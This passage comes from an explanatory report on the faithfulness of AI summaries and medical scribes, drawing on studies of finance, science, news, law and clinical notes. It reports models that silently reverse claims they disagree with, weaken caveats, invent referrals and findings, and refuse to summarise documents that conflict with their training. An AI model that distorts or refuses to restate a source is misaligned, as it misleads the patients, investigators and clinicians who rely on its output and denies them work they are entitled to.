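Whoever writes the tool's standing prompt can reduce this loss. When the researchers told the model to keep the relevant caveat or comparison with each point, the share of filings with a changed judgement fell to 21.2 per cent. The share for calls, which had lost less context to begin with, fell only slightly, to 22.1 per cent. A more elaborate method had two models write competing summaries and an AI agent check their disagreements against the source before choosing one. Both shares then fell to just below 20 per cent, still well above the level for rereading.

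Some models also made the judgement more bearish in their summaries, and others made it more bullish. A supplier that replaces one model with another may therefore change the slant of every summary without making any of them obviously worse.

AI models made the decisions in this experiment, and human investors might have reacted differently. The compression was also severe, like reducing a 50-page interview transcript to two pages. A longer summary would have room for more of the caveats.

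Scientific summaries lose qualifiers too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Typically, a finding that a treatment was effective in one trial became a claim that the treatment is effective. Three models (DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain a broad generalisation. Most models did this even when the prompt asked for accuracy, so a deployer can't rely on such a general instruction, though the more specific one in the financial study did better.

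### Sources that contradict what the model has learned

A language model generates each word using both the text it is given and the patterns it learned in training. These usually lead to the same wording, but when a record contains something unusual, the learned patterns can shift the summary towards what such documents normally contain.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of short documents to measure this. The two documents in a pair followed the same template and presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one, the claim agreed with what models generally accept as true, and in the other it conflicted. The researchers asked models to summarise both documents, and a separate AI judge assessed whether each summary reported the claim unchanged. A summary also passed if it reported the claim and then added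 a clearly separate disclaimer. They define the faithfulness gap as

FaithGap = FaithRate(confirming) − FaithRate(opposing)

where FaithRate is the percentage of summaries that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on about 99 per cent of the documents it agreed with and 66.7 per cent of those it didn't, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. That was the largest of the 22 model versions tested. The smallest, 3.8 points, belonged to a small open model without explicit safety training.

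The same models summarised the confirming documents almost perfectly, so an inability to summarise can't explain the gap. Larger models often did worse. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers infer that a larger model's learned view of the facts is more firmly fixed and that it detects conflicts better. The gap nearly disappeared on political, moral and unsettled scientific topics, where a model has no confident answer that could override the source.

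Models also altered harmless conflicting claims, such as wrong answers to mathematical problems, though less often than claims about health or social groups. When the researchers asked a question about the document instead of asking for a summary, the open models had an average gap of 9.5 points on factual and mathematical claims and 30.6 points on safety topics.

### Training that rewards safe wording

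The larger gap on safety topics comes partly from the last stages of training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it on examples of good answers. Many developers then use preference training, which teaches the model to favour whichever answer in a pair was rated higher by people or another model. A rater looking for harmless answers may prefer one that avoids repeating a dangerous claim, even if the user only asked what the document claimed.

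Zahraei and colleagues looked for silent reversals, in which a summary states the opposite of the source's claim with no hint of the change. They could see when these appeared in Tülu 3, an open model, because its developers published a version from each training stage. On safety topics, the 70-billion-parameter version reversed 6.2 per cent of the opposing claims before preference training and 46.9 per cent after it. The share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9 to 36.3 per cent. Hedging, which a reader might notice, rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 per cent.

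An investigator might ask a model to summarize a leaflet that urges diabetics to stop taking insulin. If the model writes that the leaflet urges them to continue, the investigator might close the file.

The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the safety data. Leaving the data out improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points after preference training but slightly worsened it on factual and mathematical topics. The overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Safety training is therefore a cause of the alterations on sensitive topics, while the model's prior knowledge accounts for those elsewhere. The scoring model used in Tülu's training usually preferred the faithful summary, though it did so in 78.6 per cent of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97.4 per cent on subjective ones.

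These figures do not measure error on ordinary records. The researchers wrote most of the rejected claims to be false or harmful, and a model has no such reason to reject a blood pressure reading or a landlord's address. The near-perfect scores on the confirming documents are mildly reassuring, but the judge checked only the main claim, not every name and number.

When the researchers asked models to summarise 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, 37.2 to 45.7 per cent of the summaries were unfaithful. The models mostly weakened the claims. Silent reversals were far rarer than with the invented studies, occurring in only two of 4,592 responses, possibly because the posts asserted their claims less forcefully.

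The headline gap also counts refusals as unfaithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to summarise 46.6 per cent of the opposing documents on safety topics and silently reversed only 1.3 per cent. A refusal is a nuisance, but it leaves the record unchanged, and the user knows to read it. Reversals matter much more when choosing a tool for a court or a hospital.

Some official records contain claims that a model might resist. A witness statement may quote a threat or a slur, and a patient may describe symptoms that make no medical sense. The researchers say, for example, that a note should preserve such a patient's account, but they did not test records of this kind.

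Deployers have few ways to fix this. An explicit instruction to report the source faithfully helped most of the 15 models tested but made five worse. Faithfulness in Google's Gemma 3 12B fell by 26.3 points on some safety topics. The instruction barred the model from adding its own judgement, which ruled out the separate disclaimers that had let it repeat a claim and disagree openly. Retraining worked better, cutting the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points when the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs to favour the faithful summary. Because this fix requires the ability to retrain the model, the case against the developer is stronger for this kind of error than the case against the doctor or the ministry.

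### Errors that build up over repeated rewriting

An AI restatement often becomes the source for another, as when an AI scribe turns a transcript into a note and then the note into a letter. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how much of a document survives a long series of rewrites. The researchers chose edits that a second edit should exactly undo. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges them in date order. If the model makes no errors, the result matches the original, so the researchers needed no human-written answer for comparison.

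The study put 19 models through ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields. Software written for each field compared the content and ignored harmless differences. In a recipe, for instance, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms did not count as an error, but changing it to 800 grams did.

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
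|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The first three, which were the best in the test, lost about a quarter of the content on average. About 80 per cent of the total damage came from large failures, meaning single round trips that lost at least ten percentage points. In other rounds the models preserved nearly everything. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest more often left it in place but with errors. Someone reading a set of accounts may notice a missing entry but is less likely to notice a wrong amount, because it looks like any other.

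Because of this pattern, a reviewer who finds the first few edits perfect may relax and miss the one that ruins the file. A short trial can also mislead a deployer. The models GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 preserved almost the same amount after two edits (91.5 and 91.1 per cent), but after 20 edits GPT-5 had preserved 48.3 per cent and Kimi K2.5 64.1 per cent.

Few official records go through 20 rewrites. A consultation might go through three or four, and after four edits the best three models still preserved 89 to 94 per cent. The edits were also complicated reorganisations of whole documents, which is a different task from summarising. Longer documents fared worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 per cent of documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 59.9 per cent of documents ten times as long.

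Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised software, and that documents in the programming language Python lost less than 1 per cent on average. In the paper itself, four models did slightly worse with basic file-editing tools than without them. More sophisticated tools might help, but a supplier that relies on them should be able to produce results for its own product.

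### News answers and legal research

The best-known tests of AI answers about the news come from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, more than half of the answers had significant issues. Almost a fifth of those that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, as DW (2025) reports. That summer, 22 broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants for a second round. The EBU and BBC found that 45 per cent had a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user.

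That figure covers several kinds of fault. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 31 per cent of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20 per cent had major accuracy errors. Google's Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The 20 per cent figure is more relevant to altered records, but it doesn't measure faithfulness either, because it includes outdated information, which an assistant can give by accurately restating an old article.

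The EBU and BBC report that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds, in a comparison limited to the BBC's own results. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there appears to have been no third round so far. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 study alongside the EBU's call for enforceable accountability.

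Other teams have since run their own tests. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that could get the facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so subtly lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Similarly, the financial summaries kept the headline but omitted the caveat.

The standard measurement for legal research comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. The tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of them. An answer counted as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the test covered errors in finding authorities as well as in restating them. The suppliers have since had two years to improve their products, so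 the figures are now mostly of historical interest and shouldn't be used to judge the current versions.

The more recent evidence in law is mostly errors that courts have noticed. Charlotin's database shows that the problem persists, but we can't calculate an error rate from it because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, or how many misdescriptions went unnoticed.

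### Why the rates differ so much

Reported error rates vary partly because people count different things. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful passages in summaries by small open models. Llama 3.1 8B produced at least one unfaithful passage in 17 per cent of its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. In those summaries, about 8 per cent of the tokens were unfaithful. If faulty and sound summaries were about equally long, about 1.4 per cent of all the text was unfaithful. A supplier could therefore advertise 1.4 per cent and a critic could quote 17 per cent for the same output.

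Longer documents are more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each sentence wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that a document of *n* sentences contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, a note of 20 sentences has an 18 per cent chance of containing an error, and a report of 100 sentences has a 63 per cent chance. Real errors may cluster, in which case fewer documents would contain errors, but those documents would contain more of them. Since people sign whole documents, the error rate per document is more useful to a signer than the rate per sentence.

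The definition of an error matters just as much. Lee and colleagues counted changed judgements as errors, even where every remaining fact was correct, while Zahraei and colleagues counted refusals. The definition can even reverse a ranking, as it did when Liu and colleagues checked science-news summaries against two different standards. The Home Office's two failure rates for asylum summaries are also hard to compare, because the test changed.

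The measured rate also depends on the task. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often its own detector flags their summaries of articles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.4 per cent on the original version. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports 16.05 per cent for the same model on another leaderboard, FaithJudge, which uses a different automatic judge and a wider range of tasks, including answering questions from supplied articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that this judge agrees with people more closely than earlier automated methods do, though automatic judges still make mistakes.

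Conversations seem to be harder to summarise accurately than articles. The Llama model that erred in 17 per cent of its news summaries erred in 30 per cent of its summaries of short chats. In one chat that Huang and colleagues reproduce, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. In one summary of the chat, Robert provides the address. Medical consultations and asylum interviews are also conversations, so a low error rate on news articles is weak evidence that a tool will handle them well. Medical notes have their own error rates, which depend on the same choices about what to count.

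Error rates also vary with a model's size and release date. A Llama model with about 1 billion parameters made errors in 83 per cent of the chat summaries, compared with 30 per cent for the 8-billion version. In the editing test, OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 per cent with GPT-4o to 71.5 per cent with GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o. Old error rates therefore probably exaggerate the problem in current AI, but progress has been uneven. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, and the faithfulness gap widened as models grew.

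### What recent models score

Liu and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of summaries by humans and models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People ranked the summaries without knowing who had written them, and placed the human one above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The human summaries also scored higher on four automated methods that check claims against outside sources, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. They remained more faithful when the researchers changed the prompt and when they told the models to correct their own work. The gap in faithfulness grew when the researchers commissioned new summaries that the models could not have seen in training.

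These results suggest that AI summaries are not yet as faithful as careful human ones. They don't show that an AI scribe is worse than a doctor typing notes at the end of a long clinic, because the human texts were reference summaries written for research, not during a working day at a clinic.

Current models have no single error rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, which may well do better. But a hospital or ministry can tell little from the published results about how its own tool will perform once it runs on a newer model.

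## What errors in medical notes look like

The evidence is better in medicine than in most fields because people have checked notes from products that doctors already use against recordings. Published error rates vary widely here too, but certain mistakes recur.

### Ontario's test of 20 approved scribes

Doctors in Ontario, Canada, can choose a scribe from 20 suppliers approved by Supply Ontario, the government's purchasing agency. During the selection, Supply Ontario gave all bidders the same two recordings of simulated consultations and asked for the notes their products produced. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, which helped design the process, then assessed whether each note was accurate and complete.

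According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, the evaluators found mistakes in notes from all 20 suppliers that later won approval:

- Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

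One fabricated statement was "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. This may be more dangerous than an invented blood test. A doctor who reads that a colleague found no masses may see no reason to look for one, whereas a laboratory would soon discover that nobody had ordered the test.

These figures count suppliers rather than notes. The 20 suppliers submitted 40 notes, so between 30 and 60 per cent of the notes named the wrong drug. The auditor doesn't identify the drug. If one recording contained a drug name that is easy to mishear, that one word could account for all twelve failures, and the products would be better at recording other drugs than the result suggests. But drug names that sound alike are a well-known hazard, and a buyer could easily test the products on them.

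Accuracy hardly affected which suppliers won. It was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or about 4 per cent, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Bidders needed 371 points in total but no minimum score for accuracy, so a product could score zero on it and still be approved. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's view that accuracy should have counted for more, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

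These errors occurred in a test, not in a patient's file, and OntarioMD has issued guidelines on how doctors should review the notes. But the test was lenient, because suppliers produced their notes offline and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. They only had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes. Doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note before using it.

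The defence also leaves the doctor to catch errors that the evaluators had already seen. A doctor who bought an AI scribe from the approved list might reasonably have assumed it could record a prescription correctly.

### Errors that patients found

Similar mistakes have reached real patients' records in England. In a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults commissioned by Healthwatch England in April 2026, 69 per cent said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90 per cent were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but some patients may not have been told, so they would have little reason to check their notes for a scribe's typical mistakes.

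Besides the lost "null", the watchdog's warning includes three errors that could each cause a different problem. The patient whose drug the scribe swapped could take the wrong medicine. The one whose letter left out the instruction about migraine medication could run out of it. The invented advice to continue taking Prozac created a false medication history, and a later doctor might avoid prescribing something because it interacts with Prozac, which the patient isn't taking. The Next Web does not say who noticed each error or whether anyone corrected it, but it reports that patients are often the ones who notice.

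That is partly because of how Healthwatch collects its evidence. If a doctor corrects a drug name before filing the note, the patient never learns of the mistake and can't report it. The cases show that some errors get past doctors, but not what share doctors catch.

In a better-documented Australian case, Rebecca Green agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe at their first appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, she read a letter from the urologist to her family doctor that said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms. She had never taken them. The letter also suggested that the mushrooms could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney (Gefen, 2026, *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*). The false statement had become part of the medical reasoning, and it might have led another doctor to stop looking for the real cause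 of the bleeding.

Green was also receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect her case. She complained, and the urologist apologised and corrected the letter. The urologist could not determine exactly how the mention of mushrooms got into the letter, but thought it was a dictation or transcription error.

This case is a stronger argument than most for holding the signer accountable. Any doctor who had taken Green's history should have been surprised to read about psychedelic mushrooms, and a quick look at the letter would probably have been enough to spot the error. Green blamed the lack of human review more than the software.

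The London man whose record wrongly listed diabetes was invited to screening, which gave him a chance to question the entry. An allergy missing from a note wouldn't prompt any letter, so the patient might not learn of the omission until somebody prescribed the wrong drug.

Some patients may face more errors than others. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch that AI-generated notes on the NHS app did not reflect what they had intended to say. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that Charlotte Blease, who studies AI in healthcare at Uppsala University, expects more errors when several people take part in a consultation, or when the patient has a complex history or limited English. Patients with limited English may also find it hardest to check the notes. Ontario asked its bidders to describe how they guarded against bias, but did not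 ask for test results.

### Counting errors in notes and summaries

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors occur. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare prompts and ways of organising the work. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

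Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 per cent) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45 per cent) contained relevant information that the note left out, and 286 of these omissions were major.

Unsupported statements appeared in 1.47 per cent of the sentences in the notes. Asgari and colleagues point out that 44 per cent of these statements were major, compared with 17 per cent of omissions. The average note had 29 sentences, so there was a major unsupported statement for every five or six notes. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major unsupported statements by more than three to one. A doctor who checks only whether each sentence in the note is true would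 miss most of the major errors.

The team then graded the major errors by risk, using a method adapted from medical device safety. They combined how likely an error was, based on how many notes contained it, with how much harm it could do, from a minor injury with a quick recovery to the death of several patients. This is more useful to a hospital than an error rate alone, because a rare error that could kill someone may matter more than a common one that causes inconvenience.

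Small changes to the instructions greatly changed the number of errors. One revised prompt told GPT-4 to include all important negations and to mark a condition's status as "unknown" if the transcript did not give it. Over 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major unsupported statements from four to one. Another change, which seemed just as sensible, had GPT-4 first extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from the list. Major unsupported statements rose from four to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. A developer therefore has to test even an apparent improvement before releasing it.

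All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, so they had an interest in a good result. They did publish their prompts, something the Home Office has refused to do for its asylum tool. The consultations were simulated and the model dates from 2023, so the error rates are a poor guide to current products.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department, condensing each from about 800 words to about 235. Two emergency doctors in training reviewed every summary. They found inaccuracies (contradictions of the note) in 10 per cent of summaries, fabrications in 42 per cent and omissions of relevant information in 47 per cent. Only a third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with 10 per cent of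 those from the older GPT-3.5.

Most of these errors were unlikely to hurt anyone. A senior emergency physician scored each one from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the average was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the diagnosis was migraine. Another summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for strokes, and a third left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye.

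The stroke diagnosis filled a gap in the text. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before releasing them for research, and in some places its software had also removed medical information. GPT-4 filled such gaps with plausible guesses 15 times, almost a third of its 48 fabrications. Doctors' working records don't contain these deletions, so the study probably overstates the rate of fabrication in normal use. But a transcript can also have gaps, for instance where someone coughs over a word, and it would be risky to assume that a model leaves those blank.

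The two studies seem to disagree about which errors are most dangerous, partly because they define the errors differently. In the San Francisco study by Williams and colleagues, fabrications had the lowest average harm score, and inaccuracies, which included contradictions, had the highest. Asgari and colleagues considered unsupported statements more serious than omissions, but 30 per cent of the unsupported statements they found were reversed negations.

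A 2026 evaluation by Bodanki and colleagues found a much higher rate in a tool that summarises hospital records within software from the American company Epic. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the team collected 706 summaries from seven hospitals and used automated software to check them one fact at a time. The software flagged 11.79 per cent of 40,452 facts as unsupported, or about seven of the roughly 60 facts in an average summary. The share of summaries with at least one flagged fact must be far higher than 11.79 per cent, unless the flagged facts were concentrated in a few summaries.

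This result depends on the checking software. Physicians agreed with it on 97 per cent of facts, but that test covered only five summaries. If the remaining 3 per cent were all false alarms, and the same rate held for the other summaries, about 9 per cent of the facts in the summaries would still be fabricated.

The published percentages are easier to compare once they refer to whole documents.

| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues | Bodanki and colleagues |
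|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI restated | Transcripts of mock GP consultations | Emergency doctors' notes | Records of hospital stays |
| Who checked the result | Doctors | Emergency doctors in training | Software, tested against physicians |
| Published rate of unsupported content | 1.47% of sentences | 42% of summaries with a fabrication, 10% with an inaccuracy | 11.79% of facts |
| Unsupported or contradicted items per document | About 0.4 | About 0.6 | About 7 |
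| Omissions | About 3.8 per note | At least one in 47% of summaries | Not part of the 11.79% |

The first two studies' results are close, although their published figures differ by a factor of nearly thirty. If the errors in Asgari and colleagues' notes were spread at random, about 35 per cent of the notes would contain at least one, not far below the San Francisco figure. The Epic tool's rate remains much higher. The tool has to summarise an entire hospital stay, and it drew on an average of only 5.8 per cent of the available notes. Some selection is sensible because hospital files are repetitive, but a summary can't include a test result from a note the tool never used.

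The Epic tool was also inconsistent. When clinicians regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9 per cent of 385 pairs. Some of the differences may reflect new entries in the file. Where they don't, two doctors who ask for a summary of the same patient could get different information.

### Plans that nobody made

Many of these errors concern the patient's future care. Excluding the 15 filled gaps, 27 of the remaining 33 fabrications in San Francisco were about follow-up care. GPT-4 invented specialist appointments in 11 cases and advice on when to return to the emergency department in seven. The Ontario products invented referrals and blood tests. Asgari and colleagues found that major unsupported statements were most common in the plan section of the note.

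Such notes usually end with follow-up arrangements, which is probably why a model adds them even when the doctor didn't arrange any. GPT-4 included information that wasn't in the note, even though the San Francisco prompt prohibited this.

An invented plan can cause harm without looking medically wrong. A patient who reads that a neurologist will see them may wait for an appointment that nobody has booked. The family doctor may read the same sentence and decide that no referral is needed.

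Models also record plans as carried out when clinicians had only considered them. In one of Fox and colleagues' test consultations, a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). In San Francisco, GPT-4 reported an interim plan as the final one in two summaries, and in another it recorded that a patient had received a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but nobody had given.

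These errors are hard to spot by searching the source, because it contains the words "thumb splint". The checker has to read on to the point where the clinician changes their mind. That clinician will probably remember which support they used, but a colleague who later reads the note has no reason to doubt what it says.

Because the errors cluster, a developer could test for them with recordings in which the doctor arranges no follow-up or reverses a decision. A clinic could ask doctors who are short of time to read the plan and the drug names first. Neither step would help much with omissions, which can occur anywhere in a note.

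### How doctors' own notes compare

Doctors also forget things, mishear patients and write down the wrong drug, so the errors in AI notes need to be compared with those in notes doctors write themselves. One patient told Healthwatch that a recent clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Research comparing the two kinds of notes has had mixed results.

In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues asked clinicians to write notes from the same kind of transcripts the AI used. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more unsupported statements than the AI's but fewer omissions. The team also cites earlier research in which the average human-written note had one error and four omissions. GPT-4 did better in one of the team's best experiments, with about 0.1 unsupported statements and 2.2 minor omissions per note (three and 54 across 25 notes). But different reviewers produced the GPT-4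 figures and the earlier ones, and the clinicians in the team's experiment worked from a transcript and had not met the patient.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting research on AI summaries of medical text, cites a study in which AI summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as experts' summaries in 45 per cent of comparisons and better in 36 per cent. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. Published hallucination rates range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent.

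*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* found that physicians did better than AI at writing the notes emergency staff use to hand a patient over to another team. Reviewers gave the top mark for correctness in 91 per cent of ratings of physicians' notes and 65 per cent of ratings of AI notes. On patient safety, the physicians' notes averaged 4.50 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.06. The AI notes were mostly good, but the physicians' notes scored higher on every measure, including readability.

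Newer models may have narrowed the gap. In a 10-week pilot at a Stanford hospital unit, 11 doctors received nightly draft summaries from a system using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford University (2026) reports that the summaries were safe, that errors were rare, and that the doctors felt much less burnt out, though they saved only a modest amount of time. TechTarget notes that the doctors could choose whether to use each draft. Doctors who are less burnt out may also make fewer mistakes elsewhere, which a comparison of notes would not show.

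If scribes turn out to make fewer errors than doctors, hospitals will have a good reason to use them. But a lower error rate would not have helped Rebecca Green, whose urologist couldn't explain a sentence in a letter sent in the urologist's name. Doctors who write their own notes also make mistakes, but they can usually say where the information came from.

The comparison also depends on how doctors edit a draft before it is signed. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, piloted an AI tool on 100 hospital admissions. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of those written by physicians. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. The junior doctors may have edited the AI drafts less often because they were already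 so well written.

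## Whether people or software can catch a small change

In most clinics, one clinician reads and signs an AI-drafted note before it enters the record. Holding the signer accountable prevents harm only if they can find an error in the time available. It is fair to blame a signer who skipped the check if signers can usually catch such errors. If they usually can't, an injured patient still knows whom to complain about, but the wrong sentence stays in the file and the signer becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The deployer would then have to pay for a better check, or the developer would have to build one.

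### What doctors missed in emergency discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the most direct evidence, a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers assigned 153 children who were going home to two groups. Staff assembled the discharge document from standard templates for one group and started from an AI draft for the other, using a language model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

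The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were clearly reading them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support (82 per cent), but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly (27 per cent). With 22 errors of each kind, neither rate is precise, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

A doctor who has just seen the child is more likely to notice an invented statement than a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because the wrong expansion appears where the doctor expects a medical term and already knows what it should be. For example, a doctor might type that "BS" were normal, meaning breath sounds, and the draft might say "bowel sounds". Both are routine findings, so the sentence looks fine to someone reading quickly.

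The reviewers rated no discrepancy in the final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but the trial was small and took place in a single hospital. Finding no such discrepancies in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

Yesil concludes that counting edits doesn't prove a record is safe. A hospital that tracked only edits would have seen doctors change 83 per cent of the drafts, and might have assumed the doctors were catching the errors.

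### Planted errors and missing facts

Researchers can also plant errors in a text so that they know exactly what there is to find. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors did about equally badly on errors and omissions, catching a quarter to a third of each.

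Doctors in such an experiment have no memory of a real consultation to draw on, so they may do worse than they would in their own clinics. The experiment better reflects the position of a doctor who signs records at the end of the day or for a colleague.

People have been much better at catching other kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, cites work in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. One likely reason is that speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which alerts the reader, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

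*CARE* (2026) tested software that flags omissions. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 medical documents with an AI summary beside the source, and were asked to mark important source sentences that the summary had left out. Without the software's help, they found 50.4 per cent of the omissions. This is better than the result in the message experiment, but these clinicians had the source in front of them and were looking specifically for omissions.

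Other studies measure whether doctors would approve a text, which is easier to test than whether they can find its errors. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays, half summarised by AI and half by clinicians. Twelve doctors, who did not know which were which, approved 92 per cent of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70 per cent of the clinicians'. These approval rates don't show whether the AI summaries were better or their errors were harder to see.

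Editing can also make a draft worse. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote 300 discharge notes unaided and another 300 by editing AI drafts. Assessors scored the unaided notes 4.03 out of 5 for completeness, the edited notes 4.23 and the untouched drafts 4.34, so the doctors had apparently removed some useful information. The edited notes were still more correct than the unaided ones.

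### How long a check takes

The Korean physicians took a median of 32 seconds to finish a note from a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds to write one unaided. Half a minute is enough to read a short note, but it leaves little time to compare the note with anything except memory.

According to *For the record*, clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, a doctor with thirty notes would spend two and a quarter hours editing. Replaying a 15-minute consultation would take another 15 minutes, so hardly anyone will do that for every patient. In practice, the signer checks the note against memory, which works for a surprising diagnosis but less well for a dose.

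Clinicians' own estimates of the time they save call for some caution. Nadalini and eight colleagues (2026) ran a nine-week pilot at a Dutch academic hospital, in which 86.9 per cent of users reported spending less time on documentation. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) notes that the actual time saving in the Stanford pilot was modest compared with the doctors' sense of reduced effort. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 message conversations found that drafts could sometimes add editing work because they missed the clinical context.

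A modest saving may mean that doctors are checking properly, and a deployer should probably worry more about a very large one.

### How one wrong sentence gets lost in a good summary

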